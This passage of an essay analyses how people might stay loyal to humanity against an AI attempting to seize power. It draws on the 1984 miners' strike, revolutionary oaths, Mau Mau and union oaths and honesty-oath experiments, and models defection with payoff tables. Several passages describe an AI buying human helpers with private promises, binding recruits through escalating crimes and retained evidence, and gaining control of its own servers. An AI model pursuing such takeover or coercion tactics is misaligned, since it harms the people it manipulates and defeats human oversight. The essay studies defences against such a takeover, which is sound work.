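A striking miner's diary, reproduced in Orgreave Truth and Justice Campaign's *PART TEN*, records that at the beginning of November 1984 he had two children, aged four years and 14 months, and no fuel for the house. The council gave him one bag of fuel a week, which he would have to repay after the strike. He stayed on strike, but a parent in his position could have gone back to work without being greedy or indifferent to other miners. Hunger also makes people respond to offers they would otherwise reject, so a movement that cannot feed its members should expect to lose some of them.

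Other miners disagreed with the strike itself. Some thought uneconomic pits had to close, or that Scargill was using the union to fight an elected government. Nottinghamshire's miners could also say that they had voted and were respecting the result, and they saw the Yorkshire pickets as the ones defying a democratic decision. The NUM had no good answer to this because it had refused to hold a national ballot. Hansard records that its executive refused again in November 1984.

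Bernhardt and Spicer model circumstances in which everyone, including the workers still on strike, gains when some employees cross the picket line. They do not claim that this is typical, but the possibility means that the harm a strikebreaker does to colleagues depends on the dispute, and that a union's leaders may be wrong about what would serve their members.

These excuses do not all apply equally well to people who side with an AI. Someone who does so to get medicine for a sick child has an excuse much like the hungry miner's, and it would be reasonable to punish that person less. Disagreement is a weaker excuse for siding with an AI than for breaking a strike, because a strikebreaker leaves others free to keep arguing and organising, while helping an AI seize power might end that freedom for everyone. Having no say is a reason for organisers to consult people before asking them to make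 sacrifices, but it does not entitle anyone to decide for everyone else that the AI should rule.

### Where the comparison fails

An employer still needs workers after a strike. The Coal Board had to run its pits with the men who had opposed it, which limited how harshly it could treat them. Those who went back early also remained useful to the Board for as long as it wanted coal. An AI may need human help only until it has enough robots, and after that neither its helpers nor its opponents would have any bargaining power. The controllers' strike is closer to the AI case in this respect, because the government found it could do without the strikers.

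Strikers who lose usually survive, and most miners went back to their old jobs at their old rates of pay. They could also end the strike together when the hardship became too great, as they did in March 1985. Loyalists fighting an AI might have no safe way to give up, so they could hold out longer than strikers or seek individual deals much earlier.

The Board's bonus was public, a striker could find out exactly what it was worth, and a court could have made the Board pay it, whereas an AI's promise might be private and unenforceable. Everyone in the village would also see a striker go back to work, but someone who defected to an AI could keep working among loyal colleagues for months.

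A union can also learn from defeat and try again. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas point out in *Why Are There Strikes?* (2020) that a union may accept the losses of a strike to build a reputation for resisting unfair offers, which makes the employer more careful next time. People who resisted an AI and lost might not get another chance, so they would have to earn that reputation before the struggle began.

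## Using oaths and irreversible acts to make leaving costly

Loyalists can prepare for a struggle by making it harder for themselves to change sides later. One way is to swear an oath, so that defecting means breaking their word. Another is to burn bridges, doing something irreversible that removes the option of changing sides. The phrase comes from armies that destroyed a bridge behind them so that their soldiers could not retreat.

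### How each device changes the sum

Someone who breaks an oath may feel guilty, lose friends or fear divine punishment, whoever wins the struggle. If this cost is s, the gain from defecting becomes G = P·r − (1 − P)·F − d·H − s. Suppose all 1,000 people in the running example have sworn an oath, and the reward and punishment are still 10:

| Cost of breaking the oath (s) | Gain to the first defector | Tipping point | Gain to the last defector |
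|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.04 | 405th defector | 5.95 |
| 1 | −5.04 | 505th defector | 4.95 |
| 3 | −7.04 | 705th defector | 2.95 |
| 6 | −10.04 | None | −0.05 |

Even a weak oath could keep some people loyal. A person who thinks every number of defectors is equally likely gains 0.96 by defecting, so they would stay loyal if breaking an oath lowered their payoff by 1. The later punishment would have to rise by more than 2 to have the same effect. But some people would feel nothing on breaking an oath, and any shame will fade if everyone else breaks theirs too.

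Irreversible acts instead reduce the reward for leaving. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is sincere. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

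The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't get it cancelled. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. An AI could similarly offer to cover the loss for a loyalist who had put up a deposit.

Suppose instead that a loyalist does something the AI would never forgive, such as publicly exposing its agents. No promise of a reward would then be believable, so r is zero. Even if humans never punished anyone, the last of the 1,000 would now lose 0.05 by defecting. However, the AI may take revenge if it wins. If its revenge would leave the loyalist 10 worse off, their expected payoff falls from 70 to 67 when everyone else is loyal, and from 20 to about 12 when everyone else defects. People who trust the others to stay loyal therefore lose little by taking such an irreversible step, though each would still prefer somebody else to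 do it.

An AI might also lack human resentment and take back anyone useful. People can rule out defecting more reliably by getting rid of whatever the AI wants from them. A technician who destroys the only key they hold has nothing left to offer, but the AI has to know this, or it may still threaten them.

### The French Revolution

On 20 June 1789, deputies of the Third Estate, who represented French commoners, found their meeting hall at Versailles closed. They moved to an indoor tennis court and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. According to EBSCO's *Oath of the Tennis Court*, Jean-Joseph Mounier proposed the oath and Martin Dauch was the deputy who refused it. The others let Dauch record his objection beside his name. Several hundred deputies swore, but History Skills' *What was the Tennis Court Oath?* notes that not all the elected members were present.

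Three days later, the king ordered the deputies to meet separately from the nobles and clergy again. They refused to leave, and on 27 June he gave way. The oath had shown each deputy that he would not be defying the king alone. But a majority of the clergy's deputies had already voted to join them, and Paris was on their side, so they might have held out without the oath.

The Assembly kept its word and completed a constitution in September 1791. Mounier, alarmed by the violence of October 1789, gave up his seat before then and later left the country. Jean-Sylvain Bailly, who had administered the oath, stayed and became mayor of Paris. According to the University of Oregon's *Tennis Court Oath (Annotated)*, radicals hated him after his police fired on demonstrators in 1791, and he was executed as a counter-revolutionary in November 1793.

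By then the revolutionaries had also made it harder for themselves to turn back by executing the king. The Convention, a new assembly, had abolished the monarchy in September 1792, but its members disagreed about whether to try him. According to Amis de Robespierre's *Ça s’est passé en janvier 1793*, the Convention decided to judge him itself because papers from a secret iron cupboard in his palace proved that he had been dealing with foreign rulers. In January 1793, each deputy announced his vote aloud. There were 387 votes for death, 26 of which came with a request to debate a delay, and 334 for other penalties or a suspended sentence. The king was guillotined on 21 January.

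Philippe Le Bas, a deputy who had voted for the death of Louis XVI, wrote to his father that the roads were broken behind them and they had to go forward whether they liked it or not. Another deputy, Pierre-Joseph Cambon, reportedly said that they had landed on the island of liberty and burnt the ship that brought them. A restored monarchy was likely to treat the deputies who had voted for the king's death as murderers, so they had a strong reason to keep fighting.

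The vote gave the deputies no such reason to be loyal to one another. Within eighteen months, revolutionary courts had sent dozens of them to the guillotine, including Robespierre, and many of the dead had voted for the king's death. The deputies' break with the monarchy also turned out to be repairable. When the king's brother took the throne as Louis XVIII in 1814, his constitutional charter forbade inquiries into past votes. Many of the surviving deputies who had voted for death nevertheless supported Napoleon when he returned in 1815, and a law of 1816 banished them. Between Napoleon's return and that law, one of them, Joseph Fouché, served briefly as Louis XVIII's police minister because the king needed him.

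### The American Declaration of Independence

The 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence, most of whom signed in August 1776, pledged to one another "our Lives, our Fortunes and our sacred Honor". They were committing treason, and Congress did not order a printing with their names until January 1777.

Rebels who had committed treason could still be pardoned, however. In November 1776 the British commander, William Howe, offered a pardon to any rebel who declared obedience to the king within 60 days, and thousands of people in New Jersey accepted. Loyalists captured the signer Richard Stockton there at the end of that month, and he seems to have accepted too, though some biographers dispute it. He later swore allegiance to New Jersey.

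No other signer is known to have gone back to the king. The pledge may have helped, but the signers were already the most committed people in the colonies, and few of them faced Stockton's choice in a British prison. Two of them also had less chance of being forgiven if they gave up, because General Thomas Gage had excluded Samuel Adams and John Hancock from the pardon he offered everyone else in June 1775.

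### The Mau Mau oaths

Mau Mau was a movement, mostly of Kikuyu people, that fought British rule and the loss of land to white settlers in Kenya in the 1950s. Its organisers held secret ceremonies, often at night, where people swore to keep the movement's secrets and called down death on themselves if they betrayed it. Fighters took a further oath to kill when ordered. By some estimates, up to 90 percent of Kikuyu adults took at least the first oath.

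Many people who took the Mau Mau oath in colonial Kenya had little choice. Organisers beat people who refused and killed some, including Christians who objected on religious grounds. Louis Leakey, an anthropologist who advised the colonial government, argued that a forced oath was not binding under Kikuyu custom.

The government declared an emergency in October 1952 and made administering the oath a capital crime. It also paid Kikuyu ritual specialists to hold cleansing ceremonies, which were supposed to release people from their oaths. Later, officials detained tens of thousands of people without trial and pressed them to confess their oaths before release. Guards tortured many of them, and beat eleven to death at Hola camp in 1959.

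Only a minority of those who took the Mau Mau oath ever fought for the movement. By 1954 the Home Guard, which fought for the colonial government, had about 25,000 members, many of whom had taken the oath. They may have joined to protect their families or land, or because the British were winning. Other oath-takers, held in detention, refused to confess for years. Since people in both groups had sworn, the oath doesn't explain either choice very well. Because so many people had sworn under pressure, having taken the oath was poor evidence of loyalty.

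### The oaths of early trade unions

Early British unions used oaths because they had no other hold over their members. In 1833, farm labourers in the Dorset village of Tolpuddle formed a union after repeated wage cuts. New members swore secrecy while blindfolded and then saw a painting of a skeleton.

Unions had been legal since the 1820s, but the authorities prosecuted six of the men under a 1797 law against secret oaths, which Parliament had passed after mutinies in the navy. The court sentenced them to seven years' transportation to Australia. The oath was meant to discourage members from leaving the union, but it exposed anyone who joined to prosecution. Public protest won the men pardons in 1836, and by then many unions had dropped their oaths.

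Two labourers who had sworn the oath, Edward Legg and John Lock, gave evidence for the prosecution. George Loveless, the union's leader, wrote that he refused a lawyer's offer of freedom in return for informing on the other members. Loveless was a Methodist preacher who had helped to found the union. His convictions probably explain his refusal better than the oath ceremony does, since Legg and Lock had also gone through the ceremony.

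### What an oath does in the laboratory

In these cases, it is hard to separate the effect of an oath from the beliefs of the people who swore it. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) came closer in *Coordination with Communication under Oath* by asking only some players to sign an oath before a game.

Researchers put 120 people in Paris into pairs for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. One player in each pair could take a safe €9.75 or rely on the partner. Relying paid €10 if the partner cooperated and €3 if not, so it made sense only for someone more than 96 percent sure that the partner would cooperate. The partner earned €5 by cooperating and €4.75 by not cooperating. Before either player chose, the partner sent a message saying whether they would cooperate.

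In half the sessions, a researcher privately invited each person beforehand to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth. Refusing cost nothing, but 90 percent signed. Another 120 people played without messages, again with half the sessions under oath:

| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| With messages: pairs reaching the best outcome | 52.7% | 75.0% |
| With messages: players who relied on their partner | 59.3% | 77.3% |
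| With messages: partners who sent an honest message | 75.7% | 93.7% |
| Without messages: pairs reaching the best outcome | 41.3% | 35.7% |

The oath had a significant effect only when players could send messages, which suggests that it did not make them more cooperative in general. It made their messages more honest, and other players trusted those messages more. An oath might likewise make declarations of loyalty more believable. But the players in Paris had no financial reason to break their word, and a defector would have one.

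A second experiment, reported in *Leveraging the Honor Code* (Hergueux, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2022), included that temptation. It used the same kind of public goods game as the Zurich study of conditional cooperators, but gave each player €10. The 180 people not offered the oath gave €3.65 on average, and the 120 offered it gave €4.85. The share who gave everything was 8.3 percent without the offer and 27.5 percent with it, but about 20 percent of each group gave nothing.

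If the 1,000 people behaved the same way, an oath would strengthen the loyalty of those already inclined to be loyal but do little to stop those most likely to accept an offer. The researchers ran the sessions with and without the oath up to two and a half years apart, so something else could explain part of the difference, though the participants' characteristics did not differ significantly.

An oath's effect also depends on its wording. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played an online game about paying tax. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. It would therefore be sensible to test several versions of a loyalty oath before adopting one.

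### Costly entry as a filter

A demanding oath can also affect who joins. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) asked why some religious groups with strange rules thrive. Members of a congregation benefit from one another's enthusiasm, so people who attend without contributing make the group worse for everyone. Leaders can't easily measure enthusiasm, but they can require distinctive clothes or forbid ordinary pleasures, which puts off people who care little about the group.

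Suppose membership is worth 5 to each of 60 committed people and 2 to each of 40 half-hearted ones. Requiring a sacrifice that leaves each person who joins worse off by 3 keeps out the 40. It also wastes 3 for each of the other 60, but they still gain if belonging to a group of only committed people is worth more than 8 to them.

Iannaccone and his colleagues later tested this with a public goods game, which they described for Oxford University Press (2013). Players could choose which group to join, and in "high sacrifice" groups each dollar they kept paid only 55 cents. If a contributed dollar returns 40 cents to the contributor, as in Zurich, keeping it leaves the player 60 cents better off in an ordinary group but only 15 cents better off in a high-sacrifice one. Free riders tended to avoid the high-sacrifice groups, and the people who joined them had less reason to keep their money.

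This filter would work less well against an AI's infiltrators, because they don't join for the benefits of membership. If joining costs 3, the AI can pay them 3 more. Loyalists would need to ask applicants for something that money can't easily make up for, such as years of work beside people who know them, or giving up sole access to a system. Giving up access would also leave an infiltrator with less to offer the AI.

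### The Oxford Oath

The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a research project at the University of Oxford, has drafted an oath for people who work on AI. OCTAI's *Methodology* describes a year of discussions among scientists, engineers, philosophers and theologians, most of them religious and many of them Christian. Engineers in the industry prompted the work, and industry leaders later helped revise the oath.

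OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* lets people swear either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience, in both cases before witnesses. They promise to work with humility, describe their work honestly and build with restraint. The promise most relevant to defection is "I will make my work governable and an enabler of proper human judgement". An engineer who secretly gave an AI control of its own servers would clearly break it. But the oath does not mention helping an AI against humans, and phrases such as "the common good of humanity" leave room for someone to argue that an AI's victory would serve that good.

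The draft oath carries no penalty, and no one checks whether people keep it. Anyone who broke it would face only guilt and a damaged reputation. By May 2026, 97 people had signed the accompanying open letter, according to OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*. They had not sworn the oath itself, whose text was still open to revision.

The letter also claims that an AI's intelligence does not give it moral worth equal to a human's, which some otherwise loyal people would reject. A loyalty oath could leave this claim out, since a person can believe in AI rights and still refuse to help an AI seize power.

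### How oaths and burnt bridges go wrong

Hergueux and colleagues based their experiment on a psychological theory that only a free choice creates commitment. People who sign an oath because they have to can tell themselves that the promise was never theirs. An AI company that made an oath a condition of employment would probably get nearly everyone's signature, and so would learn very little about anyone's loyalty.

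*Punishing those who decline.* In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 academics for refusing to sign an anti-communist declaration. The university did not accuse them of being communists, and several objected on grounds of academic freedom. A state court ordered their reinstatement two years later. People may also refuse because their religion forbids swearing oaths, as Quakerism does. Dismissing people who refuse would punish those with principled objections and miss secret defectors, who would sign without hesitation. It would also give those dismissed a grievance that an AI could exploit.

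An oath that treats any breach as final traps people who break it once. Someone who has given an AI one password, perhaps under threat, would have no reason to stop there. Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist, advised generals to leave a surrounded army a way out for a similar reason: trapped soldiers fight to the death. An amnesty can give people who break the oath a way back, and the oath itself could include a promise to report one's own breaches and to deal fairly with others who report theirs.

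An AI could also bind its recruits with oaths and irreversible acts. Hergueux and colleagues note that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, so the AI might begin by asking for a harmless favour. It could then ask for a crime that humans would never forgive and keep the evidence. A recruit who expects severe punishment if the AI loses will want it to win, so the AI no longer has to rely on the recruit's trust or affection. Demanding a serious crime would also expose undercover investigators, who would have to refuse.

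Governments have sometimes broken such a hold by pardoning serious crimes. In April 1812, during the Luddite attacks on textile machinery, four men shot William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. The Luddites swore secret oaths, and the murder seemed to leave the four no way back. But one of them, Benjamin Walker, gave evidence in return for his life, and the other three were hanged in January 1813. Walker is said never to have received the £2,000 reward. Those convictions required letting a murderer go free. A government could often avoid pardoning such serious crimes by promising leniency to an AI's recruits who come forward after the first small favour, before the AI has asked for anything worse.
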